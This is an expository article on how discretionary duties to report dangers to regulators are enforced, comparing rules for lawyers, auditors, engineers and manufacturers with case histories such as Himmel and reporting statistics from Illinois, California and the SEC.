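# Enforcement of discretionary duties to report serious harms to regulators

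## What makes a duty to report discretionary

A duty to report obliges a person or company to tell a public authority about a danger they know of. Such duties exist because the people closest to a danger, such as the engineer who runs the tests or the lawyer whom a worried company consults, usually learn of it first. Regulators see few of those test results and none of those consultations, so they depend on someone to report the danger.

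Some rules require a report whenever a listed event happens. Many others leave the decision to report, wholly or partly, to the judgement of the person who knows about the problem. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and manufacturers all work under discretionary rules. Since 2026, developers of the most capable AI models have also had some discretion over what they report under California's SB 53. It is hard to find out whether anyone is ever punished for keeping quiet under such rules, partly because the rules differ so much in what they demand. They fall into four kinds, from loosest to strictest.

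| Kind of rule | What it demands | When silence breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to report | Nothing. The person may disclose the danger | Never |
| Duty to decide | The person must consider whether to report, and may then choose not to | When the person skipped the considering |
| Judgement-based trigger | The person must report once the matter looks serious, material or likely enough | When the matter had crossed that threshold |
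| Fixed-event trigger | The person must report when a listed, observable event happens, whatever they think of it | When the event has happened and the deadline has passed |

Permissions, duties to decide and judgement-based triggers are all *discretionary duties*, because the reporter decides, at least at first, whether to report. A permission is not quite a duty, but it is often the only rule a profession has on reporting, so leaving it out would mean missing the most interesting case. The fixed-event trigger is not discretionary and is useful mainly as a comparison for the others.

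### One heater and four people who know

Take an invented company that sells a gas room heater. The heater meets every written safety standard, but a laboratory test shows that a valve can start to leak after a couple of winters and set the casing alight. Nobody has been hurt yet. The company's lawyer knows about the test, and so do its auditor, its design engineer and its head of quality control, whose knowledge the law will treat as the company's own. None of them tells any authority. (No single country supplies all the rules that follow, so the example borrows from several.)

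The lawyer has done nothing wrong under Rule 1.6(b) of the American Bar Association's model rules, the standard example of a permission to report for American lawyers. According to the ABA's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016), the rule "permits but does not require" the disclosure of client information. The official comment on the Kansas version, in the Kansas Courts' *Confidentiality of Information*, adds that a decision not to disclose "does not violate this Rule". Even with a signed note in which the lawyer admits to knowing about the valve and choosing to keep quiet, a disciplinary board would have no case under this rule. If anything, the lawyer takes a greater risk by speaking, since a lawyer may reveal only as much as he or she reasonably believes necessary, and revealing more is a breach.

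Permissions also differ in what they cover. The Kansas permission covers crimes that the client is going to commit, while the ABA's model rule covers reasonably certain death or serious injury, so a dangerous heater that breaks no criminal law might be reportable only under the ABA's rule. A permission in a professional code also determines only what that code requires. Other rules of conduct can still compel disclosure, and legislatures can go further. Green and Zacharias argue in *Permissive Rules of Professional Conduct* that lawmakers have no automatic reason to defer to a profession's decision to make disclosure optional.

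The auditor has to do something. Since July 2017, the model code of ethics written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) has set out how accountants should respond when they come across a client's "non-compliance with laws and regulations". The code does not require the auditor to look for a leaky valve, which is hardly an accounting matter, but this auditor already knows about one, and the company may well be breaking the law by not telling the product-safety regulator about it. The IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) lists products harmful to public health or safety among the matters that can justify going to an authority.

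What the auditor must do is work through a series of steps:

1. Find out what has happened, which includes discussing it with management.
2. Advise management to put it right, and to report it where the law requires a report.
3. Judge whether management's response is good enough.
4. If it is not, decide whether the public interest calls for something more, such as telling an authority or giving up the client.
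5. Write down the reasoning.

After taking all these steps, the auditor may still choose not to report. The IESBA staff document *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2019) states that the Code "does not require disclosure" and warns that resigning is no substitute for the other steps.

An auditor who took every required step, noted the reasons and told nobody outside the company has probably complied with the code, while an auditor who ignored the breach has violated it. The people who bought the heater are equally badly off in both cases. To discipline the second auditor, a professional body would have to prove that the auditor knew of or suspected the breach, that the breach was more than clearly inconsequential, and that the auditor missed a required step. Much of the evidence would be in papers the auditor wrote.

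The auditor has to ask what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude, so in theory a professional body could also argue that no such person would have stayed silent about a heater that burns houses down. But some of the relevant factors have nothing to do with the heater. According to the IESBA, one of them is whether the law gives the auditor credible protection from liability and retaliation. An auditor in a country with weak protection for whistleblowers therefore has a defensible reason for silence, however dangerous the valve is.

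Suppose the design engineer works in British Columbia. Section 58 of the province's Professional Governance Act imposes a duty that depends on individual professionals' judgement. A registered professional must report another when there are reasonable and probable grounds to believe that the other's practice may pose a risk of significant harm to the environment or to people's health or safety. The OSPG's *Duty to Report to Regulatory Bodies*, guidance from the provincial office that oversees the professions, mentions clear penalties for failing to report. If a colleague who is also registered approved the valve and is still approving it, the engineer breaches the duty by keeping quiet about that colleague, although the same facts left the lawyer blameless.

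The regulator would still have to show that the engineer had the grounds and that the possible harm was "significant", which the Act doesn't define and the OSPG thinks nobody can pin down in advance. It would also have to tie the danger to an identified professional, because the duty concerns people's practice and not products as such. If the leak came from a supplier's bad batch of metal, there may be no registered professional at fault, in which case the engineer owes no report under section 58. The engineer also owes no report if the mistake was their own, since the duty is to report other registrants. These gaps make more sense if the aim is to police a profession than if it is to keep dangerous heaters out of homes.

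A manufacturer's duty to report under section 15(b) of the American Consumer Product Safety Act also depends on judgement. The manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The regulations explaining this duty define "immediately" as within 24 hours (CPSC, 2019). A firm that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

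The company may use its judgement, weighing how useful the heater is, how many people are exposed, how bad a fire would be and whether a safer design is feasible. The regulations give the example of a sharp knife, which can hurt people but is not defective for that reason. Unlike the lawyer's, though, the company's sincere opinion does not settle the matter. The CPSC asks what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known and concluded, and it treats the company as having information once that information reaches an employee who can understand what it means. To win a civil penalty, the CPSC must prove what information the company's people had and when, that this information reasonably pointed to a reportable danger, and that the company did not report in time. It need not prove that anyone at the company grasped the danger, because "knowing" in this law includes what a careful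 person would have found out.

An honest belief that the risk was small is thus a complete answer for some reporters and a weak one for others. The company can rely on it only if the belief was reasonable, and a dispute about that would involve technical evidence about valves, with experts on both sides.

Suppose that over two winters three of a company's heaters catch fire, three badly burned customers sue, and the company settles with each of them. These settlements set off a fixed-event trigger. The U.S. Code's *Information reporting* provision, section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, requires a manufacturer to report when at least three suits over death or grievous bodily injury from one model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third, even if the company settled only to save on legal fees and still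 believes the heater's valve is safe. A regulator can prove a breach from the court files and the dates.

CPSC (2010) explained that section 37 does not involve the "discretionary judgment" that section 15 reports do. It described the newer duty as a safety net for hazards that firms have left unreported, whether on purpose or by accident. Section 37 still leaves some room for judgement, since a manufacturer can argue that the three heaters were different models or that one of the injuries was not grievous.

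The clearest examples of duties that leave the reporter little judgement come from workplace safety. If the heater kills a technician on the company's own test bench, the employer has eight hours from learning of the death to report it to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Even a fatal heart attack at work must be reported, and under OSHA's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* (2026) the agency's local director then decides whether to investigate. This moves the judgement from the employer, who has a reason to keep quiet, to an official. The drawback is that the report arrives late. A duty triggered by the three lawsuits or the technician's death would not have brought the valve to anyone's attention in the first winter, when section 15(b) already could.

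### What counts as enforcement, and what counts as a report

In what follows, enforcement means a formal consequence for failing to report: discipline by a professional body, a fine, a prosecution or a court order. The people in the heater story can face many other unpleasant consequences that are not enforcement.

The burned customers' lawsuits are one example. They may cost the company far more than a penalty would, but they are about the fires, and the customers could have sued even if the company had reported the valve on the first day. Professional rules sometimes deliberately separate lawsuits from breaches of the rules. Under the Kansas Courts' *Scope*, a note that introduces the state's conduct rules for lawyers, breaking a rule should not in itself give anyone grounds to sue the lawyer. Lost reputation is also separate from a formal penalty. The same note relies first on voluntary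 compliance, then on peer and public opinion, and only "finally" on disciplinary proceedings. The company might also dismiss the engineer for hiding the problem or, more plausibly, for refusing to hide it, which is why British Columbia protects people who report from reprisals.

These pressures may well change behaviour more than fines do, but they are not evidence of whether a regulator enforces the duty. A private settlement is not enforcement, although the third settlement creates a reporting duty that the CPSC can enforce.

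Reporting to a regulator means giving information about the danger to a body with legal power to act on it, whether a government agency such as the CPSC or a professional regulator such as the one that licenses the engineer. Telling one's boss is not reporting in this sense. The auditor must raise the matter with management but need not raise it with any authority, so an auditor can speak up repeatedly without having reported anything. For the company, an internal warning starts the time it has to report, and the CPSC allows about five working days for the information to get from the employee who understood it to the person responsible for reporting.

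Warning the people at risk is also different from reporting to the regulator. A company that writes to every buyer of the heater may have prevented more fires than any report would, but it still owes the CPSC a report. The duty lapses only if the company actually knows that the Commission has been adequately informed, which under the regulations means that the staff have received the details they ask for or have told the firm that they have enough. A front-page newspaper story about the valve would not normally meet this test. The Commission does not routinely release a firm's report to the public until its staff have made a preliminary finding of hazard, so someone who hears nothing about a dangerous heater cannot conclude that the manufacturer failed to report it.

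### Three ways for a duty to go unenforced

If a researcher searches the penalty and disciplinary records for cases against people who failed to report a danger like this one and finds none, perfect compliance is a possible but unlikely explanation. There are three others, and an outside observer cannot tell them apart.

Staying silent may not breach the duty at all. The lawyer is in this position, and more inspectors or larger budgets would not change it. Or people may breach the duty without anyone finding out. The auditor who never raised the heater with management has left no record of that failure, and the CPSC cannot ask for a quality-control file that it does not know exists. This kind of silence tends to come to light only after the harm, if a lawsuit or an investigation happens to uncover the relevant evidence.

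A regulator may also find a breach and choose not to pursue it. Sometimes the rules provide for this. Under the Kansas Courts note, whether a lawyer's violation deserves discipline depends on how wilful and serious it was, on any extenuating factors and on any earlier violations. A product regulator might accept a quick recall and take no action over the late report, or decide that a dispute over what a reasonable heater company would have concluded in March is not worth a year of its lawyers' time.

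The last two explanations reinforce each other. A vague threshold makes a breach harder to recognise and to prove, so a regulator that doesn't expect to prove a breach has less reason to look for one.

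## Lawyers: a permission to reveal and two duties to report

The lawyer who kept quiet about the heater broke no rule, but American lawyers are not always free to stay silent. If a client endangers somebody's life, most states let the lawyer decide whether to reveal it. If a public company seems to be breaking securities law, a federal rule requires its lawyers to warn the company's leaders. And a lawyer who knows that another lawyer is stealing from clients must generally tell the disciplinary authorities. All three rules apply to the same profession, with the same attachment to secrecy, but their results have been very different.

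### Dangers that come from clients

The ABA's rules are a model that each state's highest court can adopt, alter or ignore, and some states keep older wording. The Kansas courts still tell lawyers that they have "professional discretion" to reveal a crime that a client intends to commit. That phrase comes from the ABA's 1983 commentary, and the ABA has since replaced it with "permits but does not require".

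The ABA has greatly widened the range of dangers that a lawyer may reveal under its model rule, but it has not required lawyers to reveal any of them. In 1983 the rule covered only a crime by the client that was likely to cause imminent death or serious injury. Since 2002 it has covered any reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whoever causes it and whether or not a crime is involved.

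*Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley* (Koniak, Cohen and Cramton, 2004) describes how the ABA's code once required lawyers to disclose certain frauds that clients had committed using the lawyers' services and refused to put right. In 1974 the ABA replaced that duty with an instruction to keep quiet. Its delegates then repeatedly voted down even a permission to disclose, most recently in August 2001, a few months before the energy company Enron revealed its enormous frauds. By then most states had departed from the ABA's rule and allowed some disclosure.

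A lawyer who has the permission gets little guidance on using it. The Kansas commentary suggests weighing the lawyer's relationship with the client and with the people who might be hurt, the lawyer's own involvement, and anything that partly excuses the client's conduct. The list is not meant to be complete, but it oddly omits the size of the danger and the number of people exposed. Unlike the auditor in the heater story, the lawyer does not have to write down any reasons.

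Two famous cases show why the scope of the permission matters. In 1956 a car crash in Minnesota injured a young man, David Spaulding, who sued the drivers. A doctor who examined him for the defence found an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the aorta that could burst and kill him. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers told neither him nor his lawyer, and the case settled for $6,500. About two years later, an army medical check found the aneurysm and surgeons operated. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) the Minnesota Supreme Court let him reopen the settlement, because he had been a minor and a judge had approved the deal without knowing about the aneurysm. It did not find that the defence lawyers had a duty to tell him while the two sides were opponents.

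Under the ABA's current rule, those lawyers could have warned Spaulding without their clients' consent, but they would not have had to. Kansas permits disclosure only to prevent a client's crime, so its rule would not have allowed them to warn him about his aneurysm. Reopening the settlement hurt the defendants but did not penalize the lawyers.

In the other case, Chicago police arrested Alton Logan in 1982 for the murder of a security guard at a McDonald's. Another man, Andrew Wilson, told his lawyers that he was the killer. They wrote an affidavit, locked it in a metal box and kept the secret for 26 years, until Wilson died. He had agreed that they could reveal it after his death, and Logan left prison in 2008.

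Wilson's lawyers believed they had no discretion to reveal what they knew, though people often cite Logan's case as an abuse of discretion. The murder had already happened, so there was no future crime to prevent, and even the current model rule doesn't clearly treat an innocent man's imprisonment as bodily harm. Massachusetts and Alaska have since added wrongful imprisonment to their confidentiality exceptions. When the permission to reveal doesn't cover a danger, the lawyer has a duty to stay silent, so it makes no sense to ask why regulators don't punish the silence.

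A few states require lawyers to disclose some dangers to life, rather than only permitting it. North Dakota is the clearest example, and New Jersey, Florida, Wisconsin and Washington also do so. Under the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), a lawyer must reveal what is needed to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The harm need not be imminent; a "present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts is enough. In the commentary's example, a lawyer must tell the authorities that a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply if people who drink the water may fall gravely ill.

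This is a judgement-based trigger, and it would probably have caught both the heater company's lawyer and the lawyers who knew about Spaulding's aneurysm.

There seems to be no well-known case of a state disciplining a lawyer for keeping quiet about a danger to life, even where the rules require disclosure. This is weak evidence about how lawyers behave, because usually only the lawyer and the client know what the lawyer knew, and the client has strong reasons not to complain. A disciplinary authority would also have to show that the harm was reasonably certain when the lawyer learned of it, and a lawyer can nearly always say that it did not seem so at the time.

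### Securities fraud: up the ladder and no further

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to write minimum standards for the lawyers who practise before it. The organised bar had lobbied against the section, arguing that the states could deal with any misconduct. Koniak and colleagues harshly criticised this argument because they knew of only a few cases where a state had disciplined a big-firm securities lawyer who did not already have a criminal conviction.

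The SEC's rule, known as Part 205, took effect in August 2003. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation of securities law, or of a breach of the duties that managers and directors owe the company, must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If there is no appropriate response, the lawyer must take it to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Lawyers call this reporting "up the ladder". The duty stops at the board, so a lawyer can fulfill it without telling a regulator.

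The trigger depends on judgement, and the SEC's wording favours the lawyer. Evidence counts only if it is credible and if it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. Koniak and colleagues call this double negative troublesome. To prove a breach, the SEC has to show that no sensible lawyer could have missed the problem, not just that a careful lawyer could have seen it. The company can also answer a warning by getting another lawyer's advice that it has a "colorable" (arguable) defence. Koniak and colleagues think the SEC was wrong to borrow that idea from litigation.

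The SEC had wanted to go further. Its proposal of November 2002 included a requirement known as "noisy withdrawal". In certain situations, a lawyer whose warnings had failed would have had to stop representing the company and notify the SEC of the withdrawal. Even if the notice did not describe the fraud, the SEC would have known which company to investigate. Lawyers, law firms and bar associations objected strongly, and the chief justices of the states opposed the idea too. The SEC also put forward an alternative in which the company, not the lawyer, would report the withdrawal, but it adopted neither version.

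The provision that survived is a permission. Part 205 allows a lawyer to tell the SEC what is reasonably necessary to prevent a violation likely to do substantial financial damage to the company or its investors, or to repair the damage from one in which the client used the lawyer's services. A lawyer who warns the board without success and then says nothing to the SEC has still complied.

Koniak and colleagues use the catalogue retailer Spiegel to show what this leaves out. In 2002, against its lawyers' advice, Spiegel withheld an annual report that would have disclosed its auditor's doubts about whether the company could survive. The lawyers did not withdraw or notify the SEC. Investors would have gained little from a rule requiring the lawyers to repeat their advice to more senior people at Spiegel.

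Even the duty to report up has gone unenforced. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, a March 2022 speech to corporate lawyers, Lee (2022), then an SEC commissioner, said that the SEC had "never brought a single case" finding a violation of the up-the-ladder rule. She thought that a rule with that record might fairly count as "no rule at all". Her statement covers more than eighteen years, though it can't rule out a first case since then. Nobody else could have enforced the rule, because Part 205 reserves its enforcement to the SEC.

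It is hard to believe that every lawyer complied. Lee described several cases in which lawyers gave companies what she considered reckless advice about disclosure, and the advice then protected executives from charges. She blamed a lack of standards for judging the lawyers, and noted that the SEC generally disciplined only lawyers who had themselves broken securities law. Her account does not show how many lawyers failed to report up, but it suggests that the SEC had chosen to concentrate on the fraud itself and was poorly placed to detect such failures, since the evidence would usually be in privileged conversations between a company and its lawyers.

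### One lawyer's year of suspension

The best-known penalty for a lawyer's failure to report misconduct came from an Illinois case whose name is now used as a verb. Lawyers there may speak of having to "Himmel" a colleague, meaning to report them, according to the Illinois Courts' *Attorney Discipline* (2019).

Tammy Forsberg hired a lawyer named John Casey after a motorcycle accident. He settled her claim for $35,000 and took the money, including the $23,233.34 that was hers. She then hired James Himmel to get it back. Himmel drew up an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not start criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings against him. Himmel's fee was to be a third of anything he recovered above her original share. The *2007 Annual Report* of the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which investigates and prosecutes lawyers on behalf of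 the Illinois Supreme Court, puts his expected gain at $17,000 or more. Casey did not pay. Himmel sued him and won a $100,000 judgment, still without reporting the theft.

The ARDC took action against Casey over money he had taken from other clients, some of it after Himmel should have reported him. In January 1986 it also filed a complaint against Himmel. The Illinois rule required a lawyer with unprivileged knowledge of another lawyer's dishonesty to report it. Himmel argued in his defence that Forsberg had not wanted him to report Casey.

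Of the two panels that first considered the case, one recommended a reprimand and the other recommended dismissal, according to *The Lawyer's Duty to Report Ethical Violations* (1989). The Supreme Court of Illinois instead suspended Himmel for one year in *In re James H. Himmel* (1988). The court held that a client's wishes could not excuse a lawyer from the rule. It also rejected the claim that the information was privileged because, as Illinois Issues (1988) reported, Forsberg had discussed it in front of other people. The court seems to have given the most weight to the fact that an earlier report might have spared Casey's later victims.

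The breach was unusually easy to prove. Himmel had put the promise of silence in a written contract and stood to earn a fee from it. The ARDC could also learn the facts independently, from other clients Casey had stolen from.

The duty has limits, which explain why the profession accepts it. In its current form, Rule 8.3, it excludes information protected by attorney-client privilege. It covers crimes and dishonesty but not, for example, neglect of a case. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Skolnick v. Altheimer & Gray* (2000) that the duty requires more than suspicion but less than absolute certainty, and a lawyer has no obligation to investigate. But a lawyer who knows of misconduct the rule covers must report it even if others already have. If eight lawyers know that a colleague has shoplifted a laptop, the Illinois Courts expect all eight to report it.

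Illinois has continued to discipline lawyers for failing to report misconduct, though not often. The ARDC wrote in its report for 2007 that the court had sanctioned "a number of lawyers" for this since 1988, and gave two examples. One lawyer was suspended for a year in 1994, partly for failing to report misconduct by a judge. Another was suspended for nine months in 2000, partly for failing to report a lawyer who had used a court order to obstruct a federal investigation. Failing to report a colleague is not among the types of misconduct listed for the 125 disciplinary cases that Illinois decided in 2007, nor among the charges in the 48 disciplinary complaints that went to its Hearing Board in 2025.

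### Did the suspension make lawyers report?

The ARDC received 922 reports from lawyers and judges in 1989, the first full year after the decision, and about 500 a year for most of the next three decades. Nobody knows how many it had received before the decision, because the count began on 4 October 1988, twelve days after the court's ruling. The count had reached 154 by the end of that year. *Who's watching the lawyers?*, a 1991 magazine article by Siebert, gave a total of 1,350 for the first 20 months and said that "no one was counting" before then.

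The case is useful as evidence because the court changed the likely consequences of silence without changing the rule. But federal investigators had just exposed widespread bribery in the courts of Cook County, in an operation called Greylord. By the end of 1988, according to the ARDC's *1988 Annual Report* (1989), 50 lawyers and judges caught up in it had lost or temporarily forfeited their licences. In August 1989 the state also began opening disciplinary proceedings to the public once a formal charge was filed. Grievances of every kind rose in 1989 and 1990, so some of those 922 reports would probably have come in without Himmel.

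The surge also faded. There were about 17 reports per thousand lawyers in 1989, based on the number registered in late 1988. In 2025 there were about four per thousand (416 reports from 96,997 lawyers).

Later ARDC figures are a better guide to whether the reports were useful, because they give the number of grievances that a panel referred for formal charges and how many of those began with, or included, a lawyer's report.

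| Year | Reports by lawyers and judges | Grievances sent for formal charges | Of these, involving such a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 922 | 343 | not counted |
| 1992 | 554 | 277 | 50 (18.0%) |
| 2007 | 525 | 284 | 82 (28.9%) |
| 2013 | 485 | 144 | 48 (33.3%) |
| 2020 | 404 | 53 | 28 (52.8%) |
| 2025 | 416 | 110 | 29 (26.4%) |

The rise from under a fifth to over a half mostly reflects a shrinking total rather than the success of the reporting rule. Between 2007 and 2020, lawyers' reports that led to charges fell by about two thirds, while the total number of grievances that did so fell by more than four fifths. The latest share is back to about a quarter, but this figure is uncertain. The ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) elsewhere counts 139 grievances sent for charges in the year, which would make the share about 21%.

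There is stronger evidence that lawyers' reports are better than other people's. In 2025, the number of lawyers' reports that led to formal charges was about 7% of the number received, compared with less than 2% for all other grievances. Some of those charges will have come from earlier years' reports, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Lawyers know what misconduct looks like and can often supply documents. Even in Illinois, though, most investigations opened on a lawyer's report end without charges, according to the ARDC.

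Lawyers seem to take the duty seriously. In 2018, 288 of the 4,083 calls to the ARDC's ethics helpline were about whether the caller had to report somebody. Since so few lawyers have lost their licences for staying silent, this level of concern suggests that one memorable case can influence lawyers for years. It may also just mean that the rule is hard to apply.

### California's late start

California offers a baseline for comparison because it was the last state without a version of Rule 8.3. It adopted one in August 2023, after allegations that colleagues of the lawyer Thomas Girardi knew he was stealing from clients and told nobody. A California lawyer must now report "credible evidence" of another lawyer's criminal or dishonest conduct, and complying takes "a measure of judgment", according to the text.

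*Calif. 'Snitch Rule' Drives Atty Ethics Reports ... And Confusion* (Karp, 2024), a news article for lawyers, gave the first results of California's new rule. From August 2023 to March 2024, the state bar received 604 complaints from lawyers, 82% more than in the same months a year earlier, and 63% of them came in under the new rule. The bar's chief prosecutor, George Cardona, said that nobody could prove the rule had caused the rise, but his best guess was that it had caused at least some of it.

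Those percentages allow a rough check on his claim. An 82% increase to 604 implies about 330 complaints in the earlier period. About 380 of the 604 cited the new rule and around 220 did not. The rule probably brought in some 270 extra complaints, the difference between the two periods, and the other hundred or so that cited it may have come from lawyers who would have complained anyway. General growth in complaints cannot account for much of the increase, because the bar opened only about 5% more cases of all kinds in the year to June 2024 than in the year before, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Publicity about Girardi is harder to rule out, because it prompted the rule and came at the same time.

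The specialists who advise lawyers on ethics were less impressed by the increase. Several told Karp that it came from anxious lawyers being cautious under a rule they found vague. One of them, Ed McIntyre, thought lawyers were reporting because they feared discipline if they didn't. Another, Edward Lear, described nearly the opposite: most of his callers did not want to report and hoped he would find "any clever way" to protect them. Both accounts may be right, since lawyers who are unsure of a threshold can err in either direction, and those who hire an adviser are probably not typical. But the first account is a complaint about the quality of the reports, and testing it would require figures on how many of the extra ones led to discipline. Illinois has had such figures since 1992, but California's count of 604 shows only that lawyers sent in more reports.

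When Karp wrote, no lawyer had faced punishment for failing to report. Cardona said that the bar had not yet received any allegation of such a failure. One defence lawyer said that his colleagues in states that had had the rule for decades couldn't think of a single prosecution. That was an exaggeration, since Illinois had prosecuted at least one lawyer, but prosecutions may have been rare.

Meanwhile the office that receives the reports has more cases and fewer staff, so anyone who reports a colleague now joins a longer queue. In the year to June 2025, the State Bar of California opened a record 21,205 cases, up 17%, and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, down from 229. It gave no sign that lawyers' reports caused the growth in cases, and at only a few hundred a year they were too few to explain it.

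### Why the rules worked so differently

A compulsory rule does not explain the difference by itself. Part 205 also imposes a duty, but the SEC had not enforced it once by 2022. North Dakota's duty has produced no famous case either. Illinois had several advantages besides its compulsory rule.

One was that victims could complain to the ARDC. People whose lawyers steal from them tend to notice, and about half of the grievances the ARDC receives come from clients or former clients. The ARDC can therefore learn of a theft from the victim and then ask which other lawyers knew. When only a company and its lawyers know about a danger, there is no victim to report it, at least until somebody gets hurt.

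Another was that the duty to report colleagues rarely conflicts with the duty to keep clients' secrets. Lawyers defend that secrecy by arguing that clients who trust their lawyers will confide in them and can then be talked out of doing harm. Rule 8.3 exempts privileged information, so this argument does not apply to it. Illinois lawyers' willingness to report one another is therefore a poor guide to whether they would report their clients if required to.

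The regulators also differ, since policing lawyers is the ARDC's whole job but a small part of the SEC's work regulating the markets. The ARDC mostly deals with a different kind of lawyer. Of the 63 lawyers Illinois disciplined in 2025, 38 practised alone and only two worked in firms of more than 25 lawyers, the size of firm that large public companies tend to hire. Himmel was dealing with one client and one thief, whereas a lawyer who doubts a company's accounts is usually one of several, each with part of the information.

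In California, reports rose sharply although no lawyer there faced a case for failing to report, so a new duty, or the publicity around it, can apparently change behaviour before anyone enforces it. The effect may not last, however. In Illinois, the rate of reporting fell by three quarters from its peak, even though the state enforced its rule.

In principle, North Dakota is the fairest comparison with the ABA's permission, because its rule covers the same dangers and differs mainly in being compulsory. But under that rule the lawyer should also, where practicable, first try to persuade the client to put things right. If the toxic-waste company cleans up the water because its lawyer has threatened to go to the authorities, the duty has worked, but the lawyer owes no report and no disciplinary record or count of reports would show that it worked.

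## Accountants and engineers: a duty to decide whether to report

A North Dakota lawyer who persuades a client not to poison the water does not have to report anything. The international code of ethics for accountants also starts with persuasion, but it differs from the North Dakota rule when persuasion fails. The accountant must then decide whether to tell an authority, and may decide not to. An American law and a British law do require auditors to make some reports, and regulators have punished auditors under both. Engineers have been told, more vaguely, to notify "appropriate" authorities, and British Columbia has backed that instruction with a statute.

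### What the accountant has to weigh

The code's rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations, which accountants call NOCLAR, leave the most room for judgement when management has not dealt with a problem properly and the auditor must decide whether to go further.

Under the code, that decision depends mainly on how badly the breach could hurt investors, creditors, employees or the public. Besides dangerous products, its examples of matters that might justify disclosure include bribing officials to win large contracts and selling clients a scheme for evading tax. The auditor also has to consider whether any authority could act on the information, and whether reporting would put anyone in physical danger. The code doesn't rank these factors, so an auditor who gives more weight to a regulator's weakness than to a heater that catches fire has not obviously misapplied it.

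An auditor who has reason to believe that a client is about to break the law in a way that would cause substantial harm must decide whether to tell an authority immediately. The code permits that disclosure despite client confidentiality, but the auditor has no duty to make it, even in an emergency.

The IESBA's first draft, in 2012, would have obliged auditors to report some suspected illegal acts. Many accountants objected, and the final version kept the right to disclose but dropped the obligation, much as the SEC did when lawyers objected to noisy withdrawal.

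The final version requires an auditor who resigns over a breach to give the next auditor the relevant facts on request, even if the client refuses permission, unless the law forbids it. A company therefore can't simply switch to an auditor who knows nothing about the breach, but the information stays within the profession.

Auditors must also keep a record of how management responded, what courses of action they considered, what they decided, and why they believe they met their responsibility to the public interest. The code only encourages accountants who do other work for a client, or who work inside the company, to keep such a record.

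A disciplinary body could therefore bring several charges against an auditor:

- never raising the matter with management or the board
- never considering whether to go further
- keeping no adequate record of the decision
- refusing to brief the next auditor
- reaching a decision that no reasonable and informed third party would have reached

The first four concern procedure, and the body could prove most of them from the auditor's files. The last concerns the failure to report, and an auditor with a well-written file has a good answer to it.

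National professional bodies and audit regulators discipline accountants under their own versions of the code; the IESBA has no power to discipline anyone. A body that found an auditor ignoring a client's crime might well prefer to charge the auditor with a bad audit rather than a NOCLAR breach. Any NOCLAR cases would therefore be scattered across many countries' records and easy to miss.

### American auditors and the SEC

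In the United States, the auditor of a public company has had a legal duty on top of the ethical one since the 1990s. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The procedure, as GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) describes it, resembles the up-the-ladder rule for lawyers with one more rung:

1. An auditor who finds that an illegal act has occurred, or may have, tells management and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
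2. The auditor reports formally to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not put it right, and the auditor expects to resign or to depart from a standard audit report as a result.
3. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and to send the auditor a copy of its notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send the report to the SEC.

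The deadlines are precise, but they start only after the auditor has made three judgements, about materiality, management's response and the audit report. A company can avoid the formal report to the board, and so the notice to the SEC, if its senior managers correct the problem in time.

This process has produced few reports. The SEC had received six by December 1999, after almost four years, and 29 by 15 May 2003. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted them at the request of Representative John Dingell. He called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

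The accountants' professional body offered a more reassuring explanation, that managers and boards usually fix the problem once an auditor raises it. The law intends this, and it probably accounts for a good part of the shortfall. But GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) shows that the SEC had also looked for missing reports and found seven more cases in which an auditor might have owed one. The SEC cleared four and was pursuing enforcement cases over the other three. Three possible failures to report is quite a lot against six reports filed, although the numbers are too small to support a rate.

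The reports that did arrive were useful. By May 2003, the SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies named and was investigating ten more. It closed the other 11 files without formal action, sometimes because the company had collapsed or had already made changes that satisfied the SEC.

Between October 2000 and May 2003, the SEC also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report under Section 10A, about one for every four reports it had ever received. Six had settled. In five of these, auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid money. In some of the cases the SEC also accused the auditors of fraud or of breaking auditing standards, so the penalties can't be attributed to the failure to report alone.

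The SEC had not brought a single case under its up-the-ladder rule for lawyers in more than eighteen years. Auditors are easier to catch because they sign a public opinion on the accounts and keep working papers that attorney-client privilege doesn't protect. Companies also had to file a form with the SEC within five business days of losing their auditor, disclosing any disagreement with the auditor and any warning that the auditor could no longer rely on management's word. In the 2002 fiscal year the SEC received about 2,800 of these forms, many presumably from clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after Enron. SEC staff reviewed them all, partly to look for missing Section 10A reports. The SEC had considered requiring a similar notice from companies about lawyers, but dropped the idea.

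GAO's count predates most of the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which raised the penalties for auditors who fail to report fraud, so it is a guide only to the reporting law's first seven years.

### PwC and London Capital & Finance

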